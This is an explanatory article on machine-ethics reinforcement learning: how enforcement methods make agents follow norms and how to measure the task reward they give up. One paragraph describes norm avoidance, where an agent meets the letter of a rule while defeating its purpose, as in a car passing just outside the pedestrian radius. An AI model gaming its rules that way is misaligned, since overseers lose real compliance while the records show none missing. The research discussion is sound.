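# How much task reward agents give up to follow norms in ethical reinforcement learning experiments

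## How reinforcement learning agents are made to follow norms

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, which in research is usually simulated. It gains points for some outcomes, loses points for others, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as many as it can. Agents play video games, control robots and steer simulated cars, often very well. But they learn only what earns points, and points for arriving quickly don't cover most of what people expect of a driver.

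Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, have spent about a decade on agents that learn a task and follow norms at the same time. A norm is a rule about what the agent ought to do or not do, and which the agent is able to break. Following a norm often lowers the agent's score. The reward given up is the difference between the agent's score without the norm and its score with it. This difference depends on the game, the wording of the norm and the technique that enforces it.

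### Returns and values in a small game

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. A merchant starts on a patch of land where bandits attack. Further along the path are a rock, a tree and a market. The merchant earns 50 points for mining ore from the rock, 50 for cutting wood from the tree, and another 100 for each item unloaded at the market.

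The merchant is the agent. Its state is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, including where it stands, what it carries and whether bandits are attacking. In each state it picks an action, such as moving, fighting or extracting a resource. The task reward is the points it earns for the job itself, before any deduction for breaking a norm. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. The return is the total task reward over an episode, or the average of that total over many episodes. Training is a search for a good policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

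If the merchant fights off the bandits, takes both resources and sells them, its return is 50 + 50 + 200 = 300. If it leaves the tree alone, its return is 50 + 100 = 150.

Agents usually maximise something slightly different from this plain sum. A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for only γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its face value. The value of a policy in a given state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there onwards. Starting from the bandits' patch, the merchant collects the ore after two steps, the wood after four and the market's payment after ten. With γ at 0.9, which the three authors call typical, the values come to (calculated here from their formulas):

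- taking the wood: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ ≈ 143
- leaving the wood: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ ≈ 75

So sparing the tree reduces the return by 50% and the value by 47%. The difference can be much larger in longer games, so it helps to know which one a paper reports. For instance, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) includes the discount in its definition of the return, as many papers do, but the game scores it reports are undiscounted totals.

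The agent starts without any of these numbers. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, it estimates the discounted total reward that will follow each action in each state. After each move, it shifts its estimate for that action towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the new state. A table can hold the estimates for a small game. In a large one, a neural network either approximates them, as in a deep Q-network (DQN), or learns the policy directly, as in proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

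### Types of norm

Norms describe ideal behaviour that an agent can fail to follow, and experimenters count each breach as one violation. A wall in a maze is not a norm, because the agent cannot walk through it. The types of norm below come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Most of the examples are from the merchant game. The pedestrian crossing example is from AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld's plain-language account of their work.

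| Type of norm | Example | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The merchant must not cut wood. | It cuts wood. |
| Obligation | If pedestrians are at a crossing, nearby vehicles must stop. | Pedestrians are there and the vehicle drives on. |
| Permission, as an exception | The merchant may cut wood if it is carrying none. | It cuts wood while already carrying some. |
| Obligation with a deadline | The merchant must reach the market before sunset. | The sun sets and it has not been there. |
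| Contrary-to-duty obligation | The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas; if bandits attack it in one, it must hand over its goods. | It is under attack and keeps its goods (a second violation, on top of entering). |

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after the agent has broken another norm, are the hardest norms to handle. If a designer combines both halves of the merchant's rule into a single requirement, the agent can meet it only by staying out of danger, and an agent that is already in danger gets no guidance about what to do next. The designer has to attach a separate consequence to each half.

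Norms can also start out much vaguer than these. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives the arcade character Pac-Man a duty of benevolence. Further rules define what counts as failing to be benevolent, which results in a ban on eating ghosts. Two research teams could start with the same ethical idea, define it differently and measure different losses of task reward.

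### Why agents break norms, and why experimenters want them to

In the merchant game, the wood-cutting policy yields a task reward of 143 and the compliant policy yields 75. An unconstrained agent, meaning one trained only for task reward, will therefore cut the wood, because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. The same happens in Pac-Man. In Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's version, a food pellet is worth 10 points and a frightened ghost 200, and a player can eat at most four ghosts per game. Their unconstrained agents ate an average of 3.7 ghosts when trained with DQN and 3.6 when trained with PPO.

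Experimenters set up these temptations deliberately, because an enforcement technique is tested only by a binding norm, one that the unconstrained agent would break. If ghosts carried no bonus, an agent might rarely chase one, and a lack of violations would not be evidence that anything had restrained it. The merchant game was explicitly designed so that following the norms can conflict with the main objective. On its full map, the most profitable route runs through bandit territory.

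The amount of reward an agent gives up in one of these games therefore depends partly on the designer's choices. Doubling the bonus for eating ghosts would make an agent that obeys the ban on eating them give up far more reward, even though the ban and the agent's obedience stayed the same. The percentages are useful for comparing agents within one game, but they are a poor guide to how much reward agents give up for ethical behaviour in general.

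### Four enforcement methods

The simplest method is to subtract a fixed number of points, the penalty weight, from the agent's task reward for every violation. The learning algorithm needs no change. For the merchant, any deduction above about 103 points makes sparing the tree the better policy (calculated here, with γ at 0.9). With a smaller deduction, the agent takes the wood and accepts the penalty. Rewarding compliance is not equivalent to penalizing violations. Ciabattoni and Neufeld point out that a vehicle trivially obeys the crossing rule whenever no pedestrian is around, so an agent that earns points for obeying may learn to linger on empty roads.

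A penalty is meant to make the agent give up some reward, as when the merchant must give up the wood. An overly large weight can reduce reward further, at least in games that involve chance or a second norm. When Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler applied only the ban on eating ghosts, the Pac-Man score fell as the weight rose and then leveled off, so setting the weight too high did little harm. When they added a conflicting norm that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early on, a large weight on either norm lowered the score, and too large a weight on the ban could also lead to more breaches of the other norm.

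A constraint on expected violations replaces the price with a limit. The designer chooses a violation budget *d*, and the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[return] subject to E[violations] ≤ *d*,

where E stands for the average over episodes. Many algorithms do this by means of a penalty weight that moves during training, up while the agent is over budget and down while it is under. The budget determines most of the cost: the tighter it is, the more profitable violations the agent has to forgo. An unstable weight can add to the loss if training ends with the agent well under budget, because it has then given up reward that the limit allowed it to keep. An average also hides a good deal. A budget of one violation per episode permits an agent that commits ten in every tenth episode and none in the rest. Some researchers want the agent to stay within bounds while it is still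 learning, which restricts what it can try, and it may never discover a profitable route that breaks no rule.

A filter, or supervisor, restricts the agent's actions and leaves its points unchanged. Before each move, a separate module checks the available actions against the norms and removes the forbidden ones. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a supervisor of this sort for a simulated taxi driver with ordinary duties and special provisions for emergencies. It can remove actions, add penalties or do both, and it also explains why it allowed one action and not another. A filter can reduce reward when it doesn't match what the agent has learned. For example, a merchant may train without a filter and then be given one that blocks it from collecting wood, on a map where the tree stands off the main road. The merchant's estimates still include the price of the wood,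 so it wastes a trip to the tree. An agent that trains with the filter in place can learn not to set out. Deadlines are also difficult for filters, because no single step breaks a rule about reaching the market by sunset until it is too late to comply. The 2024 merchant paper criticises an earlier method, which put a theorem prover inside the training loop, for requiring a lot of computation and neglecting norms that unfold over time.

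The remaining method, multi-objective reinforcement learning, tracks one total for the task and one for each norm. The designer then decides how to compare policies that do well on different totals. One option is to weight the totals and add them. With fixed weights this amounts to a penalty, but keeping the totals separate lets an algorithm work out which weights lead to which behaviour. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses a multi-objective approach to design environments in which agents learn to act in line with a value.

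The other option is to rank the objectives. In a thesis on Pac-Man, Schiehl (2023) has the agent minimise its norm penalties first, then pursue its other goals using only the policies that achieve that minimum. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, also ranks the norms against each other. When its merchant agent has to avoid danger and reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline ranks higher, the merchant crosses a dangerous area once because there is no other way forward, but does not make a second, avoidable crossing to reach more resources.

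Strict ranking can make an agent give up far too much task reward when chance affects outcomes. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose top priority is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some small risk, the best policy is never to leave the garage, which gives up the entire task reward for a tiny reduction in risk. They propose a softer ranking for choosing among trained policies. Each step up the ranking multiplies a norm's weight by a modest factor (ten in their main experiments), so a big improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight slip on a major one.

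### The extent of the field

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) carried out the first systematic review of this work, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They searched seven databases for publications from before 4 January 2024 and got 605 hits. It is unclear how many papers passed their screening, since the introduction gives 62 and the method section 48. The field is small by either count, and it is young. Output rose from 2020 and was highest in 2023, the last year the search covered. The true total is probably larger, because their query required "reinforcement learning" together with a phrase such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment", and could easily have missed experiments described only in terms of safety or norm compliance.

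Of the works that the review sorts by technique, 22 changed the reward function and 8 changed the policy (counted here from its listings). Thirteen used multi-objective learning, and only three used constrained or safe learning.

Research teams seldom used the same test environments, and they generally compared an ethical agent with a baseline that made no attempt at ethics. Two papers used a version of Pac-Man in which the agent may not eat ghosts. Four papers, all from the same team, used a "public civility game" in which agents should carry rubbish to a bin and not throw it at one another. Readers can learn from such papers how much reward agents gave up compared with having no norm, but rarely whether they gave up more under one enforcement method than another.

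Most earlier methods relied on tables and small worlds, but Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's Pac-Man agents learn with neural networks. They train for up to 20 million steps in a single maze, under prohibitions, permissions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty norms. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) handle several values in a chosen order and measure how the amount of computation changes as the number of values grows. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using two agents for a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Both have the same inputs, actions, network and training procedure, and the only difference is that one earns extra reward for following three social principles. Two surveys, *Computational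 Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026), cover machine ethics beyond reinforcement learning.

Other recent authors doubt that counting violations measures what matters. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticise constraints, filters and single-reward methods, and want researchers to state the cultural assumptions behind their test environments. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, look to philosophy for clearer criteria for when an agent's behaviour counts as moral.

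The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises the doubt most directly relevant to how much reward agents give up. It describes norm avoidance, in which an agent keeps to the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose. For example, a car that must slow down whenever a pedestrian is within ten metres could learn to swerve past at full speed just outside that distance. It would have no recorded violations and lose almost no reward.

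## Calculating the reward cost of a norm

The reward cost of a norm is the unconstrained agent's mean return minus the compliant agent's. Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Train an agent for task reward alone.
2. Train another agent, in the same environment, to follow the norm.
3. Run both for many episodes and add up their task reward, leaving out any training penalties.
4. Count both agents' violations in those episodes.
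5. Subtract the compliant agent's mean return from the unconstrained agent's.

Readers need both agents' violation counts to interpret the difference in their rewards. If the unconstrained agent rarely breaks the norm, the norm isn't binding, and the difference should be near zero under any reasonable enforcement method. If the compliant agent still breaks the norm in half its episodes, the difference measures only the reward given up for partial compliance.

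A compliance score can't replace a measure of return, either. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people unless someone intervenes. It scores agents from 0 to 1 on how well they follow a ranked set of norms. In one scenario, an agent acting at random, which nobody would choose for the task, scored 0.955, compared with 0.849 for an agent trained under a constraint and 0.192 for one trained for task reward alone.

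In constrained reinforcement learning, "cost" usually means the violation signal, so the "moral cost" in *MoralityGym* is a weighted tally of broken norms and does not measure lost reward.

### A detour around a forbidden square

Suppose a robot starts at S and has to reach the goal, G. The square marked X is forbidden, and the # squares are walls.

```
S  a  X  b  G
.  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

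An agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. An unconstrained agent walks straight along the top in 4 steps, for a return of 20 − 4 = 16, and violates the norm once. A compliant agent takes a detour and reaches the goal in 8 steps, for a return of 20 − 8 = 12 with no violations. The reward cost is 4 points, or 25% of the unconstrained agent's return.

If the goal reward rises to 120, both agents behave as before and their returns become 116 and 112. The reward cost is still 4 points, but as a percentage it falls to 3.4%. On the default scale in *MoralityGym*, which gives 100 for reaching the goal and deducts 1 per step, the same detour would reduce the return by 4.2%. Readers therefore can't interpret a percentage without knowing the reward scale. Point losses aren't comparable between games either, because multiplying every reward by ten would raise the loss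 to 40 points without changing the percentage.

Discounting changes the percentage loss even more. With the goal reward back at 20, γ at 0.9 and the first step's reward undiscounted, the short path from S is worth about 11.1 and the detour about 3.9. The loss is 65%, compared with 25% for the same two paths without discounting, because the detour delays the goal reward by four steps.

### The price of morality

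Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), proposed a measure that doesn't depend on where the agent happens to start. They take the best policy for the task alone and the best policy that the norm allows, compare the two policies' values in every state, and report the largest gap:

ψ = max over states *s* of |V<sub>norm</sub>(*s*) − V<sub>task</sub>(*s*)|.

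*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021) keeps the earlier definition of ψ, called the price of morality, and applies it to simulated driving.

In the robot's world (ignoring discounting again), the largest gap is at square a. An unconstrained agent there needs 3 more steps, for a value of 17. A compliant agent has to turn back and take the whole detour, 9 steps in all, for a value of 11. The price of morality is therefore 6, although the gap from the start is only 4. The first square of the detour has a gap of 2, because an unconstrained agent would save 2 steps by turning round. The norm makes no difference in the remaining eight squares.

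The mean gap over the eleven squares is therefore 1.1 and the median is 0. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein considered the mean, median and sum but chose the maximum because it is conservative and because an average can hide the states that a norm affects. In this example, the median shows no loss of reward from the ban on X, even though some squares have a gap.

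But the maximum can overstate how much reward an agent loses in practice. A compliant robot that starts at S never enters square a, so it loses 4 points per episode, never 6. The maximum can also stay the same when task performance improves. Nashed and colleagues simulated cars merging from two lanes into one and gradually loosened a utilitarian norm, which required each car to consider the others' delays. At some points, the looser norm led to a policy that did better at the task, but ψ did not change because the worst-affected state had not changed.

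If every episode starts in the same state and rewards are not discounted, the gap from the start state equals the gap in average episode return, apart from sampling error and imperfect training. The two gaps differ when only one is discounted, as above, or when episodes start in different states. If half the robot's episodes started at S and half at a, the gap in average return would be 5.

Violation budgets make the maximum harder to define. Suppose the designer allows the robot an average of half a violation per episode. Its best policy from S is to choose between the two routes by coin toss, for a mean return of 14. If it takes the top route, it reaches square a and then always crosses X, so it commits one violation from a onwards, twice the budget. Its value at a is 17, the same as the unconstrained agent's. If the designer instead applied the budget afresh at a, the robot could cross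 X only half the time from there, and its value would be 14. The gap at a is therefore 0 if the budget applies from S and 3 if it applies afresh at a.

A constraint on an average can make the best policy depend on where the agent starts, whereas an unconstrained task always has a policy that is best from every state. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses a 1996 example by Haviv in which a constrained policy is best from the start but not from a state the agent later reaches. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the best policy depends on the probability of starting in each state. Banning certain moves outright avoids the problem, because removing them leaves an ordinary unconstrained task.

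A policy can be optimal from its starting state and still choose badly in other states, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that the standard linear program for constrained problems leaves the agent's choice arbitrary in any state it never reaches. Svegliato and colleagues use a linear program of this type. In the robot's world, a solver could return a compliant policy that walks into a wall forever at square b, which the robot never visits, and a maximum over all states would then come from that square. Researchers who report ψ should either solve for a policy that is best from every state or take the maximum over reachable states only.

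For most experiments, the gap in average return is more useful because it describes what the agents did. The price of morality suits a designer better when they don't know where the agent will be when the norm starts to apply.

### Three denominators

To turn points into a percentage, the researcher has to divide by something. The robot's 4-point loss looks like this under three choices:

| Divide by | Goal pays 20 | Goal pays 100 | Goal pays 120 |
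|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline's return | 25% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| The baseline's lead over a random agent | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| The best return under the norm | 33.3% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

The simplest denominator is the baseline's return, which any paper with an unconstrained agent reports. This works well when a return of zero has a natural meaning. In the driving simulations by Svegliato and colleagues, rewards represent time spent, so the percentage is roughly the increase in journey time. If the zero point is arbitrary, so is the percentage. The percentage can also become enormous when the baseline's return is near zero, or change sign when it is negative.

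Dividing the lost reward by the unconstrained agent's lead over a random agent gives a measure that doesn't depend on where the reward scale puts its zero. A robot that steps either way with equal probability takes 32 steps on average to reach the goal, so its average return is −12 when the goal reward is 20. The unconstrained agent scores 28 points more. Raising the goal reward increases both returns equally, so the lead stays at 28 and the middle row of the table doesn't change. It would change if episodes had a time limit, because the random robot would sometimes fail to reach the goal and so miss the larger reward.

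Scores normalised in this way are common in reinforcement learning. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to compare tasks whose rewards differ in scale and even in sign. Subtracting the random agent's score matters because that score varies between tasks. In the tables of *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is about −289 on a simulated running task called HalfCheetah and about 120 on one with a humanoid body. Dividing by the random agent's score works less well. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) found that this turned ordinary scores of 10 to 20 in the game Freeway into thousands, because the random agent scored almost nothing. In Asteroids, no learning agent's normalised score was above 1.

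Dividing by the baseline's lead over random play works poorly when that lead is small or negative. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) had to invert its fraction when both the new agent and the baseline did worse than random. Some papers also clip normalised scores at zero, which would hide part of the reward lost to a norm whenever the compliant agent scores below the random one.

The third option, the best return attainable under the norm, measures the temptation to break it. The robot can score at most 12 while following the rule, and a third more by breaking it. The 12 is also a fair target for a trained agent. A compliant robot that scores only 11 has lost 5 points against the baseline, but only 1 of those points is due to poor play. It has achieved 92% of the best return possible under the norm.

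This benchmark can mislead when the supposedly compliant agent still commits some violations, because the agent may then earn more than the best fully compliant policy. Tercan and Ozay address this with a form of regret (the shortfall from the best possible result). They compare a policy that exceeds its limit with the best policy allowed the same excess, so the agent gets no credit for points it gained by breaking the rules. However, calculating this regret requires knowing the best attainable return, which is usually unknown in a large game.

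Within one game, it is enough to report the points lost and the baseline's return. For comparisons between games, the safest of the three measures is the loss as a share of the baseline's lead over a random agent, though it can't correct for how much extra reward each designer made available for breaking the norm.

### Zero violations and nearly zero

So far, the robot has always moved in the direction it chose. Many grid worlds, including the one in a 2020 demonstration by Svegliato and colleagues, add a small chance of slipping sideways. Their robot crosses a library with duties to stay quiet and keep its distance from people, and the longer path that respects those duties has a price of morality of 12.7, or 15.2%. The duties come with a tolerance, the total penalty the robot may accumulate on average, which matters a great deal when the robot can slip.

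Suppose the wall beside the robot's detour has a gap with a second forbidden square behind it. As the robot passes, it has a 1% chance of slipping in and having to step back out. This lowers its mean return only from 12 to 11.98 and causes about one violation per hundred episodes. Suppose also that a perfectly safe route takes 18 steps, for a return of 2.

An agent that tolerates 0.011 violations per episode takes the 8-step detour and gives up 25% of the baseline's return, while one that tolerates none takes the long way and gives up 88%. Avoiding the first 99% of violations lowers the return by 4 points. Avoiding the last 1% lowers it by another 10, or about 900 points per violation avoided.

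If the 18-step route didn't exist, the only policy with no risk would be to stay at S. Episodes are limited to 50 steps and each step spent waiting loses a point, so the robot would finish with −50 points. The reward cost would be 66 points, more than 400% of the baseline's return. Neufeld and colleagues' example of a parked self-driving car shows the same problem without numbers.

Readers can easily miss whether a paper's formal definition of a norm rules out violations entirely or tolerates a small amount. Svegliato and colleagues (2021) model divine command theory, the view that an act is wrong if a divine authority forbids it, as a rule that every chosen action must have zero probability of leading to a forbidden state. They model prima facie duties, which are moral duties that can conflict and outweigh one another, with a tolerance instead. The percentage of reward lost under a zero-probability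 rule isn't comparable with the percentage lost under a rule with a tolerance, even if both rules forbid the same things.

Sometimes no policy satisfies the norm. When Nashed and colleagues added a risk of accidents to their merging task, no policy could meet their version of the Golden Rule at any tolerance below 0.5. The reward cost is then undefined, and researchers should report it as undefined rather than as 100%. Nashed and colleagues' utilitarian norm always allowed some policy, but they warn that its price of morality can be unbounded. Each car loses a point for every time step before it merges, so a car that keeps giving way could lose points indefinitely.

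### Choosing the baseline

In a world as small as the robot's, a computer can find the exact best policy with and without the norm, so any difference in return between the two is due to the norm alone. In larger games, the agents with and without the norm both have to learn their policies, so each return depends on how well training went as well as on the norm.

The unconstrained agent's mistakes reduce the estimate of how much reward is lost by following the norm. For example, if a robot trained without any norm never discovers the short path, it takes the detour and scores 12. The compliant robot also scores 12, so the ban on X appears not to reduce reward. The compliant agent's mistakes increase the estimate, and the two errors cancel only if they are equal.

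Using a theoretical maximum as the baseline doesn't solve this. The maximum score in Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man maze is 1,795, but their unconstrained agents averaged 1,490 and 1,498, about 83% of it. Measuring the compliant agents' losses from 1,795 would attribute to the norm some 300 points that the unconstrained agents couldn't collect either. In other environments, the maximum may be unattainable. *Co-Design Gym* (2026), a benchmark for designing robot bodies and their controllers together, derives its maxima from reward formulas and physical limits, and describes several of them as loose. Measuring from a loose maximum inflates the loss in points, while dividing a loss by one shrinks the percentage.

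So in a large game it is better to compare two trained agents, one with the norm and one without, provided that both had a fair chance to learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control and asks researchers to tune it with at least as much care and computing power as the method being tested. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar warning about untuned baselines, and recommends including both a random agent and an "oracle" with information that the learner lacks. A weak baseline usually makes a new algorithm look better than it is. In a norm experiment, the baseline is the agent without the norm, so if it is poorly trained, the norm appears to reduce reward by less than it really does.

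Treating all agents with equal care is hard because compliant agents tend to get more tuning. Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 settings of the penalty weights for each set of norms. Reporting the best score from this search would have favoured the compliant agents, since some of the best scores are due to luck. They instead evaluated the chosen weights separately and averaged the results over 20 independently trained policies.

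### Keeping penalties out of the return

The main learning agents in *NormGym* (2026) train on a single number, which is the reward for reaching the goal minus a step cost, a penalty for breaking the norm and a penalty for collisions. This number is reasonable for training but poorly suited to reporting results.

With a penalty weight of 3, the robot in the earlier example loses 4 points by taking the detour but only 3 by walking through X, so it walks through X. Its training reward is 16 − 3 = 13. A paper that reported this figure would show a reward cost of 3 points for an agent that behaves exactly like the baseline. With a weight of 10, the agent takes the detour and earns 12. If the researcher also deducts the penalty from the unconstrained agent, that agent's score falls to 16 − 10 = 6, and the norm appears to raise the score by 6 points. Both results depend on the weight, which the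 researcher chose. With penalties left out, the reward cost is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, and the violation counts show that the agent broke the norm only in the first.

Multi-objective methods make this calculation easy because they already keep a separate total for task reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) keeps that total alongside two ethical terms, and the task total is the one to subtract. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei study safe learning with OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Safety Gym's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, likewise recommends separate scores for return and constraint violations, both normalised against an unconstrained PPO agent. It also recommends reporting the rate of violations during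 training, which a test of the finished agent would miss.

What counts as task reward isn't always obvious. *MoralityGym* deducts 100 points from the task reward if the agent comes to harm. When the right act is for the agent to sacrifice itself, that deduction counts towards the reward cost of the norm. Without the deduction, the measured reward cost of the same sacrifice would be much smaller.

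To check a reported reward cost, a reader needs both agents' mean returns in points, their violations, and the rewards that make up the score, along with any time limit and discount. A random agent's return lets the reader recalculate the relative cost with a different denominator. The paper should also report the tolerance, how long each agent trained, how much each was tuned, how many training runs were averaged, and how violations were counted. In *MoralityGym*, for example, a norm against pushing people registers only the first push in an episode, so an agent that pushes four people has the same record on that norm as an agent that pushes one.

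## Choosing the penalty in civility gridworlds and the travelling merchant game

If the penalty for breaking a norm is too small, the agent breaks it anyway. In a small world, researchers can compute exactly how large the penalty must be. That threshold is the most task reward that any alternative to the norm-following policy gains per extra violation, so it also measures how tempting violations are.

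### The Public Civility Game

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar worked out such a threshold for the Public Civility Game. Two agents walk across a grid to their destinations. A piece of rubbish blocks the left-hand agent, which can throw it out of the way, possibly at the other agent, or push it into a bin. The right-hand agent follows a fixed routine and does not learn.

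The learning agent has three reward signals:

- **Task:** 20 points for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step.
- **Normative:** −10 for throwing the rubbish at the other agent.
- **Evaluative:** +10 for putting the rubbish in the bin.

The evaluative reward covers acts that are good but not obligatory, which philosophers call supererogatory. It doesn't depend on whether the agent breaks a norm. The agent trains on its task reward plus *w* times the sum of the two ethical signals, where *w* is called the ethical weight. A policy counts as ethical only if it maximises both ethical signals.

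The method for choosing *w* has three steps. The first is to compute the convex hull, meaning the policies that are best for some fixed weighting of the rewards. (Only weightings that treat the two ethical signals equally matter here, which saves some work.) The second is to pick out the policy on the hull with the most ethical reward. The third is to find the weight above which this policy beats all the others. In the civility game, the relevant part of the hull contains three policies:

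| Policy | What the agent does | Task value | Ethical value | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Regimented | Avoids hitting anyone but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The boundaries are the weights at which two policies tie. Throwing the rubbish at the other agent gains 4.67 − 2.27 = 2.40 points of task value and loses 10 points of ethical value, so it stops raising the total score at a weight of 2.40 / 10 = 0.24. Using the bin gives up another 1.68 points of task value for 2.4 points of ethical value, so it raises the total score only at weights above 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.7. At exactly 0.7, the regimented and ethical policies both score 2.27. With a weight above this threshold, such as 0.71, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to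 use the bin.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that a sufficient weight always exists, as long as some policy is ethical by their definition. A finite world has only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Each unethical one scores worse than an ethical one once *w* is high enough, so a single large enough *w* rules them all out.

The ethical policy gives up 4.08 of the unethical policy's 4.67 points, or 87% (calculated here). Only 2.40 of those points, or 51% of the unethical policy's total, are lost by following the norm against hitting the other agent with rubbish. The agent gives up the other 1.68 points to do a good deed that the norm doesn't require, so the 87% figure overstates how much reward it gives up to follow the norm.

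Even 51% makes the norm look more expensive than it is, because these are values with a steep discount. A later account of the game by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, from 2022, gives γ as 0.7. With that figure, the unethical policy's value is exactly what an agent would get by taking three penalised steps and then collecting the 20 points:

−(1 + 0.7 + 0.7²) + 20 × 0.7³ = 4.67.

The other two values match four and five penalised steps, so the undiscounted returns are 17, 16 and 15 (calculated here). Obeying the norm lowers the undiscounted return by 6%, and also using the bin brings the reduction to 12%. The agent arrives one or two steps late, and most of the apparent loss comes from discounting the delayed reward at γ = 0.7.

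The weight also depends on the scale of the ethical rewards, so it means little unless the paper gives the reward or penalty it multiplies. The minimum weight is 0.7 in the earlier paper, where ethical rewards are 10 points, and 7 in the 2022 account, where they are 1 point. In both cases, using the bin earns 7 points after weighting.

### Why the smallest sufficient penalty is a price

The same reasoning works for any single norm. Let *T* be a policy's task value and *N* its expected number of violations, discounted in the same way. With a penalty weight *w*, measured in points per violation, the policy scores *T* − *wN*. Let *T*<sub>c</sub> and *N*<sub>c</sub> be the same quantities for the compliant policy, which has the fewest violations possible and the most task value among policies with that few. It beats a rival with more violations when

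*T*<sub>c</sub> − *wN*<sub>c</sub> > *T* − *wN*, or equivalently *w* > (*T* − *T*<sub>c</sub>) / (*N* − *N*<sub>c</sub>).

The fraction is the task reward that the rival gains per extra violation. Since the compliant policy has to beat every rival, the threshold is the largest of these fractions:

*w*<sub>min</sub> = max over rivals of (*T* − *T*<sub>c</sub>) / (*N* − *N*<sub>c</sub>).

In the small merchant game from earlier, cutting the wood brings 50 points immediately and another 100 at the market six steps later. When the agent is at the tree, these rewards are worth 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103 points, so the penalty had to exceed 103. At the start of the episode, the gain is worth only 68 points, but the violation is four steps away and is discounted too, so it counts as 0.66 of a violation. Dividing 68 by 0.66 gives 103 again. The penalty weight must therefore exceed the gain as valued at the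 moment of the violation, which can be well above the value lost at the start of the episode.

The penalty needed to prevent each violation also differs from the total reward an agent gives up by complying. Suppose an unconstrained agent earns 100 points with ten violations, a second policy earns 95 with one violation, and the compliant policy earns 50 with none. Following the norm gives up 50 points, or 5 per violation avoided. The minimum penalty weight is 45, because the second policy earns 45 more points than the compliant one with its single violation. A designer who set the penalty at 6 based on the average would get an agent that still broke the norm once per episode.

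The weight does limit how much task reward the agent gives up. The unconstrained agent is one of the alternatives used to set the weight, so its advantage in task reward can't exceed *w*<sub>min</sub> times its extra violations. In the example the limit is 450 points, nine times the actual loss of 50. In the small merchant game, which has only one tree to cut, the limit equals the actual loss.

Raising the penalty above the minimum doesn't change the best policy when there is one norm and the compliant policy breaks it as rarely as possible. A margin is still useful in practice, because just above the minimum the compliant policy scores almost the same as the next-best policy, and an agent whose estimates are slightly off could easily choose the latter.

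### Who pays when a norm helps the group

In the experiments so far, the learning agent has given up task reward to behave well and received nothing in return. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023), two learning agents share a supply of apples, and one benefits when the other gives some away.

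Each agent needs ten apples to survive. If both move to the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. A donation box holds up to one, five or fifteen apples, depending on the version of the game. An agent loses a point on every step that it has fewer than ten apples, gains a point for each apple it picks and loses a point for each one it donates. The ethical signal deducts a point if an agent takes from the box when it already has ten or more apples. It adds 0.7 points for donating surplus apples while the box has room.

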